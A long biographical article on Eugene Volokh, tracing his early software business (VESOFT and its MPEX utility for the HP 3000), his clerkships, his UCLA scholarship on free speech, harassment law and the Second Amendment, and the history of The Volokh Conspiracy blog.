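# Eugene Volokh: his career from programmer and UCLA law professor to Hoover Institution fellow

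## From programmer to Supreme Court law clerk, 1980 to 1994

Eugene Volokh is an American legal scholar who writes mainly about free speech. He is a senior fellow at the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University. Before that, he taught for thirty years at the law school of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). He had already made a reputation as a computer programmer before he turned to law.

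Eugene Volokh's family left the Soviet Union when he was seven. In 1980, at twelve, he enrolled at UCLA and founded a software company with his father. He earned a bachelor's degree in 1983 and a law degree in 1992, then clerked for two judges, one of them on the Supreme Court, before joining the UCLA law faculty in 1994.

Most of his legal writing concerns the US Constitution's First Amendment, which bars government from abridging freedom of speech, press, religion, assembly and petition. Much of it has appeared in law reviews, American academic law journals that students usually edit. He also writes amicus briefs, which are written arguments that a non-party files in a court case. UCLA School of Law's page *Eugene Volokh* credits him with over 100 law review articles and over 175 briefs in appeals courts. Between studying law and teaching it, he was a law clerk. Law clerks are lawyers,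 usually recent graduates, who spend about a year researching and drafting for a judge.

### The boy programmer

Volokh's father, Vladimir, had an advanced university degree but started in America as a computer operator. His mother, Anne, had a degree in literature and worked as a secretary. Seybold (1999) interviewed father and son about the next few years for *Fathers pass 3000 to next generation*, a profile in a computer trade newsletter. Vladimir took Eugene along on evening jobs, at first to play computer games, and then had him write a program that printed business cards, four to a page. "It was just a loop and a write statement," Eugene recalled, but he found it fun and useful. Later an employer let Vladimir keep a terminal at home, and Eugene's playing around turned into work.

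Eugene had finished his high school's mathematics at ten, according to *UCLA alum goes from programmer to law professor*, a 2014 interview in the Daily Bruin, UCLA's student newspaper, and at twelve he was a full-time university student. He was also programming for pay. Vladimir told Seybold that a real estate company gave his son a certificate of appreciation for an application he wrote there, which persuaded the parents to take the work seriously. They set up the company, VESOFT, partly "to kind of bypass the child labor laws", so that clients would be buying from a firm and could not be accused of exploiting a child. Eugene wrote the programs and Vladimir sold them. At fifteen, Eugene had a B.S. in math-computer science.

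### What MPEX did

VESOFT's main product was MPEX, a utility program for the HP 3000, a Hewlett-Packard computer that businesses used for jobs such as accounting. MPEX extended the computer's operating system, MPE. *Getting More from MPE* (Volokh and Volokh, 1981), a paper for a users' conference in Orlando, explained where the idea came from. In 1980 the two were writing an accounts payable system, software that tracks what a business owes, at a site in Los Angeles. The system began as about 20 separate programs and settled at about 35. MPE let a programmer compile, edit, copy or rename a single program, but offered almost no way to do those things to all 35 at once.

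Their example was a change to a shared library, a file of definitions that many programs in the COBOL language copy into themselves when they are compiled, that is, translated into a form the machine can run. Change the library and every program that uses it needs compiling again. Under MPE that meant one program after another, by hand, and anyone who missed one left it running on the old definitions. With MPEX the programmer typed a single line:

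`%COBOL GL@.SOURCE, GL@.PUB`

The percent sign is MPEX's prompt, and the @ stands for any run of characters. The command takes every file in the group SOURCE whose name starts with GL (the usual abbreviation for general ledger), compiles it as COBOL, and saves the result under the same name in the group PUB. One line could also search a whole system for every mention of a variable, or back up all its source files.

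The important part was the "fileset", the expression that picks out which files a command acts on. Users could add filesets together, subtract one from another, and filter by size, creator, date of last use and so on. A system manager could ask for every file over 10,000 sectors that nobody had opened since New Year, then archive the lot to tape and delete it. One customer reported saving 50 megabytes of disc space just from being able to list files this way, and another saved 150 by also trimming the space that files reserved and never filled. Those were large amounts at the time. (The surviving text of the paper has 1983 dates in its examples, so the Volokhs must have revised it after the conference, and some of these features may be newer than 1981.)

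Hewlett-Packard allowed only a file's creator to rename it, a restriction that annoyed honest users and protected nothing. MPEX dropped that rule for anyone who had full access to the file. Volokh and Volokh defended the change by pointing out that a user who can read and write a file can already copy it and delete the original.

### Selling it, and writing about it

In *The Future of Third-Party Vendors in the HP3000 User Market*, Volokh (1983), then fifteen, argued that small firms could survive alongside Hewlett-Packard because they reacted faster and often charged less, and because a large company selling one text editor could never suit everybody. He sorted these firms into types: the Superman, with an unbeatable product; the Undercutter; the Innovator, who makes his money before the competition arrives; and the Improver, who fixes something the manufacturer already sells. VESOFT was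 an Improver. He warned that the manufacturer could always notice a good product and bring out its own.

Volokh wrote many such pieces, which were fun and also good for business. Alfredo Rego, who ran Adager, another Improver, wrote the *Foreword to the 1st edition of Eugene Volokh's book Thoughts and Discourses* (Rego, 1984). He introduced the collection of conference papers and magazine pieces as the work of a friend with whom he sometimes disagreed. The book included "The Truth About Disc Files", which explained 37 of the system's most common error messages, and a comic story about a programmer who must recompile 70 programs, gets no help from his system manager, and hears about MPEX in a bar. It also reprinted six "Winning at MPE" columns, in which Volokh answered questions from readers of *Interact* magazine. In a paper on security, he conceded that users are the weak link in many systems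 and that no system is completely safe, but still gave common-sense advice.

The book reached a fourth edition in 1989. In a new foreword, Robert Green, who ran the software firm Robelle, recalled explaining over dinner at the Volokhs' in 1980 how to succeed in software without capital. His advice was to find a small, ignored niche, write something good for it, then tour the users' groups giving papers full of useful tips. "Eugene must have been taking notes," he wrote. By then VESOFT had 30 employees and its products ran at about 6,000 sites.

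Ten years later Seybold put sales at more than 13,000 packages. The increase is smaller than it looks, because a site that bought MPEX and both of VESOFT's security products counts once in the earlier figure and could count three times in the later one. Either number is impressive for a family firm selling add-ons to a single manufacturer's computer.

### Whose idea was it?

In their 1981 account, the Volokhs said MPEX grew out of their own frustration with the accounts payable job. Stan Sieler, who had worked at Hewlett-Packard, gave a different version at the Computer History Museum's *Hewlett Packard Software Workshop* (2008). He said that an engineer there, Walt McCullough, wrote something like MPEX around 1979 or 1980, and that Volokh saw it and "then implemented the idea outside". Sieler added that Volokh might not remember this but McCullough did, and that he himself had found McCullough's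 program on an old tape about ten years before the workshop.

The two stories can both be true. A programmer with 35 programs to recompile would have good reason to want such a tool, and even more so after seeing a rough version. The tape is decent evidence that McCullough's program existed, but the only evidence that Volokh saw it is Sieler's memory, recounted 28 years later without Volokh there to respond. However, the 1981 paper was partly an advertisement, so its authors had little reason to mention a forerunner.

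The timing is also unclear. Another participant, Steve Cooper, remembered Volokh as a summer intern at Hewlett-Packard with Sieler as his mentor. The internship would have been the obvious chance to see an internal program, but Cooper placed it after the founding of VESOFT. If he had the order right, Volokh saw the program some other way or saw it too late to matter. Cooper's memory is unreliable, though. He also said the family came from Leningrad, but Volokh was born in Kyiv.

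Sieler did not treat it as a theft, telling the Computer History Museum workshop that commands that act on many files at once were "a very common idea". He said Hewlett-Packard left it to an outsider to build them because the company preferred major enhancements and did not see how much a small one is worth when every user gets it. If he is right, VESOFT still deserves the credit for MPEX as a product, though not for the idea behind it.

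### Why law

Volokh programmed for six years after college and then enrolled at UCLA School of Law at 21. Volokh (2014) explained in *A Life in Law*, a short piece for a magazine for gifted students, that news debates about free speech and the Constitution had always interested him, and that he wanted to work out the right answers and help put them into effect. He wanted a public life, filing briefs and going on talk shows. He thought politics, the usual route, involved too much fundraising and deal-making and too little thinking about policy, and that he was "not temperamentally suited for it".

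Volokh first planned to become a prosecutor, but he changed his mind after a year of law school. He realised that prosecutors rightly spend most of their time establishing what happened, and he cited the eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone's estimate that a hundred cases depend on a disputed fact for every one that depends on a disputed point of law. He decided to become a law professor instead, because it is mostly law professors who get to argue about what the law ought to be.

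He told the Daily Bruin a slightly different story, saying that a series of lectures on ancient Rome reminded him why he wanted this. He saw the Romans' obsession with holding office and taking part in the life of the city as natural in a self-governing society. He also thought programming had been good training for law, since the placement of a comma or semicolon matters in both. Both accounts date from about 25 years after the decision, so they may make it seem simpler than it was. UCLA Alumni's *Eugene Volokh ’83, J.D. ’92*, a profile dated 2015 but written just before he graduated from law school, similarly says that he was drawn to law by fascination and a wish for "more people-oriented activities".

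According to UCLA Alumni, Volokh was the law school's most academically successful student in nearly two decades. He earned the highest grade in 11 courses and won the Irell and Manella Prize in his class. He was also a managing editor of the *UCLA Law Review*, which accepted his student article on workplace harassment law and the First Amendment. During this time he also worked 20 hours a week at VESOFT. Stephen Yeazell, who taught him in a seminar, told the Daily Bruin that students could hand in drafts early for comment, and that Volokh kept revising and resubmitting his until Yeazell had no more suggestions.

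Volokh says he worked as a programmer for twelve years, which would put the end of that career at his graduation in 1992. He must have kept programming after that, because Seybold described him in 1999, five years into his professorship, as still VESOFT's key programmer.

### The clerkships and "A Penumbra Too Far"

He first clerked for Alex Kozinski of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states. Like Volokh, Kozinski had come to America from communist Europe as a child, in his case from Romania, and had studied law at UCLA. President Reagan appointed him to the court in 1985. Volokh then clerked for Sandra Day O'Connor, whom Reagan had made the first woman on the US Supreme Court in 1981 and who often held the deciding vote there. Supreme Court clerks help with opinions, as clerks do elsewhere, and also sift the thousands of petitions for the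 Court to hear a case.

Kozinski and Volokh also published together, though a clerk's drafting normally appears under the judge's name alone. "A Penumbra Too Far", their 1993 article in the *Harvard Law Review*, is an early sign of the position Volokh would take on free speech.

*R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992) arose after white teenagers burned a cross on a black family's lawn in St. Paul, Minnesota. The city prosecuted under an ordinance against symbols that arouse anger or alarm on the basis of race, religion or gender. Minnesota's highest court tried to save the ordinance by reading it to cover only "fighting words", insults so provocative that they tend to start a fight, which the First Amendment does not protect. The Supreme Court unanimously struck it down. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority that a government generally may not single out some fighting words for punishment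 because of their content. Four justices, including O'Connor, refused to join that reasoning and would have struck the ordinance down as too broad.

Akhil Amar, a constitutional scholar at Yale, thought that all nine justices had overlooked the Thirteenth Amendment. It abolished slavery in 1865 and gave Congress power to enforce the ban, and the Supreme Court has long read that power as reaching slavery's "badges and incidents" too. Greene (2012), in *Thirteenth Amendment Optimism*, describes Amar's argument that if racist abuse is a badge of servitude, a law that expressly invoked the amendment might be able to punish race-based fighting words even where the First Amendment would otherwise forbid singling them out. A 1968 decision gives the idea some support. In that case the Court let Congress use the same power to ban racial discrimination in private house sales, which is not slavery in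 any ordinary sense either.

Kozinski and Volokh rejected the claim that the Thirteenth Amendment "trumps" the First. In American constitutional law, a penumbra is what a provision implies beyond its words, and they used the term in their title to complain that Amar had stretched the implications of a ban on slavery too far. The two sides disagree about whether a power that courts have inferred from one amendment can justify a restriction that another amendment forbids.

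Jamal Greene, then a law professor at Columbia, was more sympathetic to Amar. He agreed that the four justices who concurred separately probably had more tolerance for laws protecting minorities. But he doubted that the Thirteenth Amendment would have saved the ordinance, which covered religion and gender as well as race and so reached well beyond anything related to slavery. He also thought lawmakers hardly needed the Thirteenth Amendment, because First Amendment doctrine already lets them punish threats and fighting words, and in 2003 the Court upheld a Virginia ban on burning a cross with intent to intimidate. Greene wrote that no court he could imagine was likely to accept an argument like Amar's. His prediction about judges leaves open whether Kozinski and Volokh had the better reading of the Constitution.

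Volokh finished his Supreme Court clerkship in 1994 and joined the UCLA School of Law faculty that year, according to the school's faculty listing, *Eugene Volokh*. He was 26. He told the Daily Bruin that his first class was older than usual, and that he made a point of wearing a necktie so that it was clear "which side of the lectern I was on".

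## Professor at UCLA: his positions on speech and guns, 1994 to 2024

Volokh mainly taught First Amendment law at UCLA, but he also often taught copyright, criminal law, torts and a seminar on gun policy. He eventually held the Gary T. Schwartz professorship. His textbooks on the First Amendment and on academic legal writing each went through several editions. He also directed a clinic in which students worked on First Amendment amicus briefs. In July 2024 he became an emeritus professor and moved full time to the Hoover Institution, which had announced the move the year before.

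Three arguments Volokh made in the 1990s, about harassment law, the internet and guns, drew published replies, and he kept returning to all three.

### Harassment law as a limit on speech

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Courts read it to cover harassment "severe or pervasive" enough to make a workplace hostile, both to the employee who complains and to a reasonable person in the same position. Words and pictures can count as harassment, as groping does. In *Robinson v. Jacksonville Shipyards* (1991), Lois Robinson, a welder, won a suit over the pictures of naked women around the yard and the remarks male colleagues made to her. The judge ordered the company to stop employees from displaying sexually suggestive pictures or bringing them to work to read.

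Volokh's student article, "Freedom of Speech and Workplace Harassment" (1992), objected to workplace harassment law as it applied to speech. The legal test doesn't depend on whether the words are threats, fighting words or anything else the First Amendment leaves unprotected, so a political opinion, a sermon or a painting can count towards a hostile environment. Employers also have every reason to be overcautious, because they pay the damages and gain nothing from an employee's joke or argument, so they will ban whatever a jury might dislike. And since the environment is the sum of what everybody says, a manager can't allow one crude joke on the condition that nobody else tells one, and the safe rule is to forbid even the first. A private employer may choose that rule, because the First Amendment restrains only government, but Volokh objected to the government pushing employers into it.

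Volokh proposed narrowing harassment law rather than abolishing it. It would still cover speech directed at a particular employee who doesn't want to hear it, but not what colleagues say to each other or put on a wall. Under that test, Robinson could have sued over the remarks but probably not over most of the pictures. The test looks weakest here, because someone who has to weld among those pictures all day may not much care whether they were aimed at her.

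Suzanne Sangree, a law professor, responded in 1995 with an article arguing, in the words of its title, that there was "No Collision in Sight" between Title VII and the First Amendment. Defenders of the law generally point out that the threshold for liability is too high for stray remarks to meet, and that an employee can't walk away from offensive speech as a passer-by can. Volokh replied the same year in "How Harassment Law Restricts Free Speech". He usually answers that the threshold helps a judge after a trial but gives a manager little guidance beforehand.

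A federal appeals court ruling that year partly supported both sides. In *DeAngelis v. El Paso Municipal Police Officers Association*, a policewoman had won a jury verdict over a satirical newsletter column that mocked women officers. The judges warned that when "pure expression" is involved, Title VII "steers into the territory of the First Amendment", which was Volokh's point. But they threw out the verdict because the columns were not severe or pervasive enough to count as harassment, so the threshold did protect the association, though only after it had gone through a trial.

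In *R.A.V.*, the cross-burning case, Justice Scalia had raised a different difficulty for Volokh by remarking that a law aimed at conduct can incidentally restrict some speech, and he gave Title VII as an example. Volokh's answer, developed in "Speech as Conduct" (2005), was that even a generally worded law restricts speech whenever it applies because of what the words communicate. Laws against disturbing the peace are also general, but in 1971 the Supreme Court protected a man who had worn a jacket with an obscene anti-draft slogan in a courthouse.

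Catharine MacKinnon rejected the premise that harassment is a free speech issue. Her 1979 book *Sexual Harassment of Working Women* had helped persuade courts that harassment is a form of sex discrimination, and in *Only Words* (1993) she argued that some words are acts. A "whites only" sign consists of words, but the law treats it as segregation rather than as an opinion about segregation. She and Volokh debated the question in an encyclopedia of the US Constitution in 2000. Her comparison works well for a foreman who tells women they have no place in the yard, because he has power over their jobs. It works less well for a colleague who argues over lunch that women should not serve in combat, which is the kind of speech Volokh most wanted to protect. Volokh has not won on the main point, since courts have continued to apply hostile environment law to words and pictures.

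### Cheap speech

Volokh wrote his first article as a professor, *Cheap Speech and What It Will Do*, in the autumn of 1994 for a *Yale Law Journal* symposium on new media. He also gave it as the keynote at a computer users' conference in Irvine, where he was listed as "VESOFT/UCLA". Some scholars argued that because only the rich could reach a large audience, First Amendment law should stop assuming an open marketplace of ideas. Volokh (1995) agreed about the problem and blamed it on the cost of distribution. He thought computers were about to remove most of that cost, and that the existing law would then work better than it ever had.

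He started with music, which he expected to change fastest. An album cost $8 to $15, of which musicians generally received less than a tenth, and shops had room only for what sold locally. He predicted that electronic databases would hold nearly all music and that people would download albums from them at home for $3 to $5. The software would suggest, for example, songs that a Tom Waits fan might enjoy. People would also order a personal radio mix by genre, taste and reviewer, free with advertisements or for a fee without them.

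Books would move to an "ebook", a searchable portable screen that folded open and held hundreds of titles. Newspaper readers would assemble their own mix of stories from several papers, and the papers would lose much of their classified advertising income. Television would become video on demand.

He also calculated that a columnist with 30,000 subscribers, each paying about $7.50 a year for a daily page printed at home, would earn half a cent a copy, or $150 a day. About half the subscription price would go to paper. That income would support a writer whose readers were too scattered for any newspaper to serve.

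All this would shift power from record labels, broadcasters and publishers to speakers and listeners. Volokh thought boycotts would lose much of their force, because they work against a company with other products to protect, but not against a rapper whose critics never bought his records. If one online service refused to carry gangsta rap, another would carry it, since starting a national service would cost far less than opening a chain of shops.

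He also saw drawbacks, since people could more easily avoid views they disliked and would have less common ground with their neighbours. Some Ku Klux Klan chapters were dormant largely because they were broke, and cheap distribution would help them as much as it helped the American Civil Liberties Union. He thought these changes were unlikely to make American society fall apart.

*The Communications Review* published a revised version in 1996, along with Volokh's reply to four critics: Brian Winston, Rob Kling, C. Edwin Baker and Carolyn Marvin. Winston, a media historian, held that established institutions usually slow a new technology until it suits them. Baker, a First Amendment scholar, doubted that markets supply the journalism a democracy needs. Both general positions bear on the weakest part of the article, its claim that competition would limit the new intermediaries' power.

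Many of the product forecasts were very good. Richard Hasen, an election law scholar, called the article "remarkably prescient" in the abstract of a 2018 paper, crediting Volokh with foreseeing services like Spotify and Netflix, tablets for reading and the collapse of classified advertising. But Hasen argued that cheap speech had also weakened newspapers and political parties, which used to stabilise American democracy. Gregory Magarian concluded in *How Cheap Speech Underserves and Overheats Democracy* (2021) that cheap speech had failed democracy in important ways. He wrote the paper for a UC Davis symposium on Volokh's article. *First Amendment News 308*, a newsletter from the free speech group FIRE, called the article "prophetic" when introducing the symposium.

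Volokh's own verdict is mixed. For the symposium he wrote "What Cheap Speech Has Done: (Greater) Equality and Its Discontents". In an excerpt on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, he observed that the response to cheap speech had included a push for more activism by private platforms, "the same sorts of oligarchic intermediaries" many people had been excited to cut out. When he serialised the 1995 article in 2025, he joked in *Setting the Wayback Machine to 1995* about smaller misses, such as the word "infobahn" and the idea that people would print out daily newsletters.

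Volokh made the bigger miss because in 1995 he set aside bulletin boards, mailing lists and newsgroups, the forerunners of social media, for lack of space, though he found them "extremely intriguing". His economics suited shops better than places where people talk to each other. A music database is easy to replace if it refuses to stock a song, but people can't easily leave a network when everyone they want to reach is on it.

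### The Second Amendment

The Second Amendment opens with a reason, "A well regulated Militia, being necessary to the security of a free State", and then bars the government from infringing "the right of the people to keep and bear Arms". In the 1990s many scholars thought this structure was almost unique in American constitutions, and some took it as a sign that the right covered only militia service or had lapsed with the old militia.

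In *The Commonplace Second Amendment*, Volokh (1998) showed that the amendment's construction was ordinary, citing dozens of similar provisions in early state constitutions. Rhode Island's 1842 constitution, for example, called the liberty of the press "essential to the security of freedom in a state" and then provided that "any person may publish his sentiments on any subject". That right is understood to cover more than writing that makes Rhode Island more secure, and more than people who own a press. Rhode Island's provision came half a century after the Second Amendment, but others were earlier. New Hampshire's constitution of 1784 described local trials as essential to citizens' life, liberty and estate, and required every criminal trial to take place in the county of the crime.

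Volokh argued that a judge could not ignore New Hampshire's rule requiring local trials just because few people today would call such trials essential. The people who wrote the rule distrusted government, and judges are part of government. He made the same point about the Second Amendment, which gives militias as a reason for the right to bear arms but does not protect that right only "so long as" a militia is necessary.

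He also argued that a rule is usually broader or narrower than the reason for it. The militia was roughly the able-bodied men between 18 and 45. A man of 50 was outside it but still one of "the people", so the right covered him. The Second Amendment's opening clause could help interpret an unclear word in the clause stating the right, but could not override a clear one. He thought "the people" was clear and "arms" was not, so the Supreme Court may have been right in 1939 to ask whether a sawn-off shotgun was any use to a militia.

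David Williams, an Indiana University law professor whom Volokh had criticised, wrote the best reply. In *The Unitary Second Amendment*, Williams (1998) agreed that the reason should not override the command but disagreed about what the command meant. He took "the people" to mean the Body of the People, a united citizenry devoted to the common good, which could rise against a tyrant on behalf of everyone. He argued that Americans are no longer united in that way, so an armed rising now would be a civil war between factions, and the amendment cannot mean what it once did. Volokh had admitted that the line between interpreting the command and overriding it might look "gossamer", and Williams also asked how such a thin line could restrain judges whom nobody trusted.

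Volokh (1998), in *The Amazing Vanishing Second Amendment*, answered Williams that the historical sources used the terms "subjects", "citizens" or "every citizen". "Body of the people" appeared in one related state provision, Virginia's, where it described the militia, not the holders of a right. Volokh argued that a body with no legal existence and no spokesman could hardly claim a right in court. He complained that Williams never applied his method to the other state provisions, where it might also eliminate the right to trial by jury. Volokh took the same approach to a right he disliked, the privilege against self-incrimination. He joked that it should be the next right to go, but he did not think judges could simply drop it.

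Williams had said that the amendment presupposed a people who were nearly all armed. Volokh replied, in part, that gun ownership had never been close to universal, and cited the historian Michael Bellesiles's estimate that perhaps 15 per cent of households owned guns in the late 1700s. Other scholars later found serious errors in Bellesiles's research. He resigned from his university in 2002, and Columbia University withdrew the Bancroft Prize it had given his book. James Lindgren and Justin Heather counted guns in early estate inventories and found them in at least half of the estates that men left. Volokh was still right that ownership was well short of universal, but the gap between then and now is not the one he described. His argument from the amendment's wording doesn't depend on that comparison.

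He presented the same list of provisions to a Senate subcommittee that September in *Testimony of Eugene Volokh on the Second Amendment*. In *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), five U.S. Supreme Court justices struck down Washington's ban on handguns and held that the amendment protects an individual right unconnected with militia service. Justice Scalia's majority opinion cited Volokh's article as evidence that founding-era documents, particularly state constitutions, commonly stated a purpose before a right. The opinion then laid down a rule much like Volokh's, that an opening clause can clear up an ambiguity but cannot limit the command. Scalia supported that rule by citing old treatises, several of which also appear in one of Volokh's footnotes. Volokh may have influenced the opinion more than the single citation shows, or both men may have independently consulted the standard authorities.

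Stevens (2008), dissenting for four justices, agreed that individuals could enforce the right but thought it covered only keeping and bearing arms for military purposes. He argued that the opening clause informs the meaning of the rest, and pointed to Pennsylvania and Vermont, whose declarations of rights expressly protected bearing arms in defence of "themselves and the state". The drafters of the Second Amendment had that wording available and left out the reference to self-defence. Ten years earlier, Volokh had cited the same two states for nearly the opposite conclusion, that "bear arms" in ordinary usage already covered more than service under state command.

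Volokh's discovery does not settle this disagreement. He showed that a stated purpose doesn't cancel a clear right, but under his rule the purpose can still help interpret an unclear phrase. Stevens could accept all the state provisions as evidence and still say that "keep and bear arms" is unclear. The disagreement then depends on how people used those words in 1791.

### Proposition 209 and the slur in class

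Volokh was also legal adviser to the campaign for Proposition 209, the 1996 California ballot measure that banned the state from discriminating or giving preferences by race or sex in public jobs, education and contracts. Opponents argued that it would end programmes that helped women and minorities overcome real barriers, and that its exception for job requirements based on sex would weaken women's protection. Volokh and Sally Pipes responded to the concerns about the measure's effect on women in a *Los Angeles Times* article. After the measure passed, he published a guide to interpreting it in the *UCLA Law Review*. The exception for sex-based job requirements applies only to "this section", so the natural reading is that it limits the new ban and leaves women's other legal protections unchanged.

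In class, Volokh quoted racial slurs in full when they were part of a case or incident under discussion. Students objected after he did this with the n-word, and in 2020 the law school's dean, Jennifer Mnookin, apologised to them. She also recognised that academic freedom protected his choice, and the school did not discipline him.

The objectors had a serious case. Black students, often only a few in a large class, heard a word with a history of violence from the person who would grade them, and then had to keep taking notes. Hearing it is painful whatever the speaker intends. Students can also follow the law without hearing it, because "the n-word" identifies exactly which word the defendant used. The objectors asked why those students should be hurt if the professor gives up so little by avoiding the word.

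Volokh set out his defence in "The New Taboo" (2021), written with Randall Kennedy, a black Harvard law professor and the author of a well-known book on the word. The article relies on the use-mention distinction, the difference between using a word and quoting it to report that it was said. For example, someone who reads out a threat from a court record isn't threatening anybody. Judges print the slur in full in thousands of opinions, lawyers have to deal with it in evidence, and Volokh and Kennedy thought law schools should train students to face ugly facts as they are. They also doubted that the taboo could stop at one word, because a school that bars quoting a slur against one group will find it hard to refuse other groups the same protection.

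The distinction is sound, but it defends Volokh against a charge of insulting someone, which most of the objectors weren't making. His argument about where the taboo would stop is better, because it gives a reason to refuse even a small concession. Plenty of teachers and newspapers avoid this one word and still quote others, which suggests that a narrow exception can last. But the *UC Davis Law Review*, which had hosted the symposium on cheap speech, later stated that its policy forbade racial slurs in general, the kind of widening Volokh had warned about.

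### In court, and in the footnotes

From 2013 Volokh also built a substantial appellate practice. By the Hoover Institution's count in 2023, he had argued more than 35 appeals and filed over 200 appellate briefs in those ten years. Schaerr Jaffe, a law firm he works with, says he has argued 40 appeals, in seven of the federal circuits and the appeals courts of 14 states. A 2026 conference biography at Stanford Law School credits him with briefs in "more than 150 cases", most of them amicus briefs. Some of the difference may come from counting cases instead of briefs, but Schaerr Jaffe claims over 200 cases, so the totals are best taken as approximate.

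The Hoover Institution reported in 2023 that judges had cited Volokh's work in over 300 opinions and scholars had cited it in over 5,000 articles. The 2026 biography puts the number of opinions at more than 425, including ten Supreme Court cases.

A citation shows that a judge or a judge's clerk found an article worth mentioning, but not that the article changed the result or even that the judge agreed with it. Citation counts also depend on an article's subject. Volokh has written at length on practical questions, such as when someone may sue under a pseudonym, that trial judges regularly have to decide and few other professors write about. An article like that can collect citations for years without anyone disputing it, and each one adds as much to his total as the citation in *Heller*.

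## The Volokh Conspiracy and the Journal of Free Speech Law

Volokh has also written for people who don't read law reviews. Before he began blogging, he and two other law professors, Larry Lessig and David Post, taught a course on internet law by e-mail to over 17,000 subscribers.

In the summer of 2001 Glenn Reynolds, a law professor at the University of Tennessee, started a blog called InstaPundit. Volokh told Roy (2008), in the Daily Bruin article *‘Conspiracy’ blog not just theory*, that he was soon "compulsively looking at" it. He kept e-mailing Reynolds questions and stories until Reynolds encouraged him to start his own blog. On 10 April 2002 he and his younger brother Sasha launched the Volokh Brothers, in a format borrowed from InstaPundit.

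The first week's posts, some of which Volokh reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *We're 15*, included a joke that "politics" comes from "poly", meaning many, and "ticks", meaning bloodsucking insects. Another post criticised a Colorado ruling that made it very hard for the government to search a bookshop's customer records. The court had reasoned that people will avoid controversial books if the government can find out what they read. Volokh copied the court's reasoning but replaced buying a book with talking to a friend. This version would let a defendant stop a friend from testifying about what the defendant had said, which no court would accept. Volokh suspected the judges of giving bookshops a privilege that ordinary people lack.

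He soon wanted more writers, so he had to replace "Brothers" in the blog's name. He rejected "Gang" and "Group" because television talk shows already used them. He explained on The Volokh Conspiracy that he liked "Conspiracy" because real conspiracies don't announce themselves. The name also made fun of Hillary Clinton's phrase "vast right-wing conspiracy" and, since most of the early members were Jewish, the old myth of a Jewish conspiracy.

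By 2008 the blog had nearly 20 writers, mostly law professors of libertarian, conservative or moderate views, though only about half a dozen posted regularly. It drew 20,000 unique visitors on an average weekday, not far short of the 30,000 subscribers Volokh had imagined for a columnist in his cheap speech article, though the blog was free. He had tried radio, television and print and found them confining. With a blog, he told Roy, "You can say whatever you want to say, whenever you want to say it."

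### The health care challenge

The blog's best-known campaign was against the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's 2010 health insurance law. The act required most Americans to have insurance or pay a penalty. Congress relied mainly on its power to regulate interstate commerce, which the Supreme Court had read very broadly. In 1942 the Court let the government limit how much wheat a farmer grew for use on his own farm, and in 2005 it let Congress ban marijuana that patients grew at home. Most constitutional scholars thought the insurance requirement was clearly constitutional.

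Randy Barnett, a Georgetown law professor and one of the blog's contributors, had argued the marijuana case for the patients and lost. He now argued that the people in the earlier cases had all been doing something, while a person without insurance is doing nothing. If Congress may regulate doing nothing because it affects a market, it may order people to buy anything, since every decision not to buy affects some market. Opponents of the law often asked whether Congress could make everybody buy broccoli. Its defenders answered that nearly everyone needs a doctor eventually, and that people who go without insurance often leave others to pay the bill, so they are already in the market for health care.

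Several of Barnett's colleagues on the blog, including Ilya Somin and David Kopel, developed the argument with him. Another, Orin Kerr, put the chance that the courts would strike down the requirement on this ground at less than 1 per cent in March 2010.

In *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012), five justices agreed with Barnett that the commerce power lets Congress regulate activity but not compel it. But one of the five, Chief Justice John Roberts, also joined the Court's four liberals in upholding the penalty as a tax, so the insurance mandate survived.

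Andrew Koppelman, a law professor at Northwestern, called the blog the "most important incubator" of the constitutional challenges. Paul Clement, who argued against the law in the Supreme Court for 26 states, wrote that in this case "a legal blog and a constitutional moment were meant for each other". Clement was likely to be generous, since he was writing the foreword to a book by the bloggers, who were his allies. Koppelman thought the challenge was wrong, so he had no reason to flatter them, but tracing the argument to a blog suited his view that it had little basis in earlier law.

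The argument could also have reached the justices in other ways. David Rivkin, who represented the states in the lower courts, had argued in 1993 that the Constitution did not allow a similar requirement in President Clinton's health plan. Barnett joined the legal team for the business federation that gave the case its name. Justice Elena Kagan rejected the argument even though she is reportedly a regular reader of the blog.

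A. E. Dick Howard, a constitutional scholar at the University of Virginia, made the more modest claim that the blog gave conservative scholars a place to develop their case and helped dispel the impression that all the experts agreed. This seems right. Judges don't like to adopt a theory that the whole profession considers silly, and two years of public argument among professors made this one look respectable. Nobody can say whether it changed a vote. Volokh himself was mainly the host, and he was not one of the six contributors who wrote the book.

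### To the Washington Post and away again

The Washington Post began hosting the blog in January 2014. The bloggers kept full control of what they wrote and received a share of the advertising revenue. They gave up part of that share so that everyone could read the blog for free for the first months. After that, it would go behind the Post's paywall, with free access for people at universities and government offices and ten free pages a month for everyone else.

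In *When Volokh Met Bezos*, a post on his blog Simple Justice, the criminal defence lawyer Scott Greenfield objected on behalf of regular readers, who would be the first to reach the ten-page limit. He had thought The Volokh Conspiracy's reader comments the best on any legal blog in its early years, partly because its readers spanned the spectrum and wrote about practice as well as theory. Regular readers could still get the posts through a feed, but Greenfield thought a blog without its conversation was just punditry. He didn't begrudge full-time writers a deal like this one, but he pointed out that law professors already had salaries.

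In *A Conspiracy of Paper*, a post on his blog The Laboratorium, the law professor James Grimmelmann argued that the partnership was bad for both the Washington Post and the Volokh Conspiracy. The Post's reporters worked under rules on corrections and conflicts of interest, and one had sold his bitcoins to comply. The Volokh bloggers were outsiders who followed none of these rules, and some were active consultants or campaigners, yet their work appeared under the Post's name in the "news" part of its website. Grimmelmann compared this to a company licensing its trademark for a product whose quality it never checks. He wanted the Post to tell readers when its usual standards applied, but not to edit the bloggers, whose independence he valued. He also predicted that a paywall would leave the blog with fewer links and less influence.

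The blog went behind the paywall after eleven months, which Volokh regretted. In *The Washington Post paywall, and accessing our blog for free via RSS/Twitter/Facebook*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, he reported "substantially increased visitor counts". But that growth came while the blog was still free, so it could not show that Grimmelmann was wrong about the paywall.

In December 2017 the blog moved to *Reason*, a libertarian magazine with no paywall. Volokh explained in the post *Our move to (paywall-free!) Reason from The Washington Post* that the Post had tightened all the exceptions that had made its paywall tolerable. He particularly wanted students and young lawyers to be able to read the blog. Greenfield and Grimmelmann had been right about the paywall, though a few years early.

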